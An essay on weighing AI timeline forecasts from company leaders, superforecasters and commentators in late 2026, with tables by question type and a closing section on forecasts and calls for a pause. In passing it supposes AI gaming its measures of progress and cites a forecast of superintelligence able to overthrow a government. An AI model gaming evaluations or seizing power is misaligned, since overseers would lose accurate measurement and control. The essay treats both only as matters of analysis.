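Cooke and colleagues cite research finding that very few experts in studies like theirs made strongly correlated errors. AI forecasters are probably less independent, because they read one another and often work together. 80,000 Hours reports that Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters, expected AGI fairly soon. One of its leaders, Eli Lifland, also worked on *AI 2027*. So did Thomas Larsen, who helped the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel write a widely read essay in November 2026 predicting superintelligence by 2030. The forecasts from Samotsvety, *AI 2027* and Patel therefore deserve more weight than a single forecast, but less than three independent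 ones.

### Weights by type of question

The evidence on past forecasts supports different weights for different questions, though not very firmly.

| Question | Who deserves more weight | Why | How much evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's next model | Its own leaders and researchers | They have seen its results and decide what to release | Small: four of six forecasts about capability or the leaders' own products came true |
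| Technical progress over one to three years | People who follow AI closely, whether or not they build it | Generalist forecasters underestimated AI the most | Moderate: hundreds of forecasters, but a small number of related questions |
| Adoption in the economy | People who study how businesses take up new technology | Company leaders expected it too soon | Very small: none of the leaders' three forecasts was clearly right |
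| Arrival of superintelligence | Nobody | Good short-run forecasters disagree about the long run as much as poor ones do | Almost none |

For a company's next model, the extra weight should go to specific claims. A company that says its model scores 80% on a particular test could be embarrassed within weeks if that is wrong, but it risks nothing by saying its next model will amaze you.

Builders probably have an advantage in forecasting the first few months of technical progress, but no study has properly compared them with people who follow AI closely, so the two groups share a row in the table.

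On adoption, there is more reason to discount company leaders' forecasts than to favor those of any other particular group. Economists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much the same forecasts as people in the AI industry, and forecasters outside the companies badly underestimated AI revenue in 2025. The evidence justifies little more than a modest reduction in the leaders' weight, such as the 0.2 in the example.

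Even forecasters with excellent records disagree widely about superintelligence. 80,000 Hours compares two groups that used the same definition of AGI. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048, while Samotsvety in 2023 gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Samotsvety's members knew more about AI, but they had also chosen to spend their time on it, perhaps because they already thought it important. Because 80,000 Hours can't tell whether knowledge or self-selection explains the gap, it gives every group some weight. This is sensible as long as each group counts once, regardless of size.

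### The disagreement in late 2026

Company leaders have become more confident during 2026, but not always more precise. Sam Altman said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Altman gave no date and said he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029. In July he had said the singularity was already here (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Nobody can score claims like these, so they deserve very little weight.

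In June, Demis Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, and by October he had shortened this to two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Reports of the October interview differ on what he means by AGI. 澎湃新闻 describes it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, while Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes it as human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. A system could meet the second description years before it meets the first.

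In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, Ma (2026) reports that Amodei expects AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. That is soon enough that his inside knowledge of Anthropic's next models can help him predict it, but "scary" is too vague to check.

Patel, who doesn't build AI, has publicly shortened his timeline. According to the Limitless Podcast, he once put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. Early in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

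Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has become good at, because both contain many well-defined problems where a computer can check whether an attempt worked. He also points to signs that AI is already speeding up research. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 worth of AI coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

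Patel (2026) answers some of his readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader asked whether he had "a real job" using AI, because the reader did and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. The objection is weak because the reader knew how today's AI performs in one job, but Patel's forecast is about AI research, and neither of them works at a frontier laboratory.

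Cindy Wu made a better objection, that most of the difficulty in building AGI is finding measures of progress that AI can't game. Patel suggested several such measures, including how fast an AI learns a video game it has never seen. He therefore does fairly well on Goldman's test of arguments, although he chose which objections to answer and the critics weren't there to reply.

Patel's change of mind should count as little new evidence to someone who already knows about the mathematical results and METR's study of Anthropic, because he relied on the same evidence, much of which came from AI companies. But he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job limited its usefulness, so he had reason to look for flaws. He belongs in the third row of the table on shared sources, among people who check an argument before accepting it.

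Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He works for Hassabis at Google DeepMind, so one of the later forecasts comes from an employee of a builder. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably take over AI research completely in 2027.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether an intelligence explosion, with perhaps a decade of progress in six months, could happen without more chips. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not in the next few years. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion.

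These people aren't all forecasting the same event:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | AGI | Two to three years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil (Google DeepMind) | The same intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
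| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Comparing Patel's 2030 with Erdil's 2040 therefore exaggerates their disagreement, since full automation could come years after the AI capable of it. Patel also gives no probability, so his "by 2030" could mean a 55% chance or a 90% chance.

Only Erdil and Kokotajlo give probabilities for the same event and date, an intelligence explosion before 2029. With equal weights, their forecasts average at least 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel could be added as a third forecast. It gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so it would presumably give an intelligence explosion before 2029 a much lower chance, perhaps 5%, which would bring the average to about 25%. Because the 5% is a guess and the result depends heavily on which forecasts are included, this method can't be more precise than "around one in four".

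Some of these forecasts can soon be checked. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. How those predictions turn out will be a better basis for weighting their forecasts than anything available now.

### What will happen and what should

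Giving some people's forecasts less weight does not silence them, because the debate is also about whether anyone *should* build superintelligence. People don't need AI chips or a record of accurate forecasts to have a view on that. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025, two days after his election, that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. Campaigners such as Public Citizen, and the many people whose jobs or safety are at stake, have just as much standing to say what risks are acceptable.

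Building AI doesn't give anyone special authority on that question either. The leaders of the top three companies all have inside information, but they recommend different things. Altman wants governments to limit how far AI's intelligence can exceed people's, as Sanders reports. Amodei called the pace of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Hassabis warns that hurried laws would almost certainly be wrong, and thinks wrong regulation is worse than none, according to 澎湃新闻.

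Builders know more about some of the facts behind these choices, such as whether a company could secretly break a limit on training. Lawmakers should ask them about that and check the answers with people who don't have shares in the company.

An opposite objection is that many moral claims about AI depend on forecasts. Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, wants a pause in developing better algorithms for frontier AI. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his reasons in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, unless developers slow down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, and a 50% chance of disaster if they continue as fast as they can. Someone who shared his values but put both risks at one in a thousand might well oppose the pause.

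This objection is right about arguments like Christiano's. He needs no forecasting record to argue that nobody should impose a large risk of disaster on everyone else, because that is a moral claim. But his claim that the risk is large is a forecast, and it deserves the same scrutiny as one from Altman or Amodei. Other moral claims, such as the claim that machines should never decide whom to kill, hardly depend on forecasts.

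Even when a moral argument rests on a forecast, the exact weights may not matter. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. No sensible passenger would board it, even though the other 70% may be right. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to prepare for AGI as they do for wars and terrorist attacks, including those they think unlikely.

Suppose the 60%, 30% and 15% in the earlier example were chances of superintelligence within ten years, and that superintelligence would have a 50% chance of ending in disaster. The risk of disaster would then be 30%, 15% or 7.5%, depending on whose forecast was right. Someone who would support a pause at any risk above 5% would support it whatever the weights. If their limit were 20%, the decision would depend on the weights. Equal weights put the risk at 17.5%, while giving the laboratory leader a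 weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each puts it at 22.5%.
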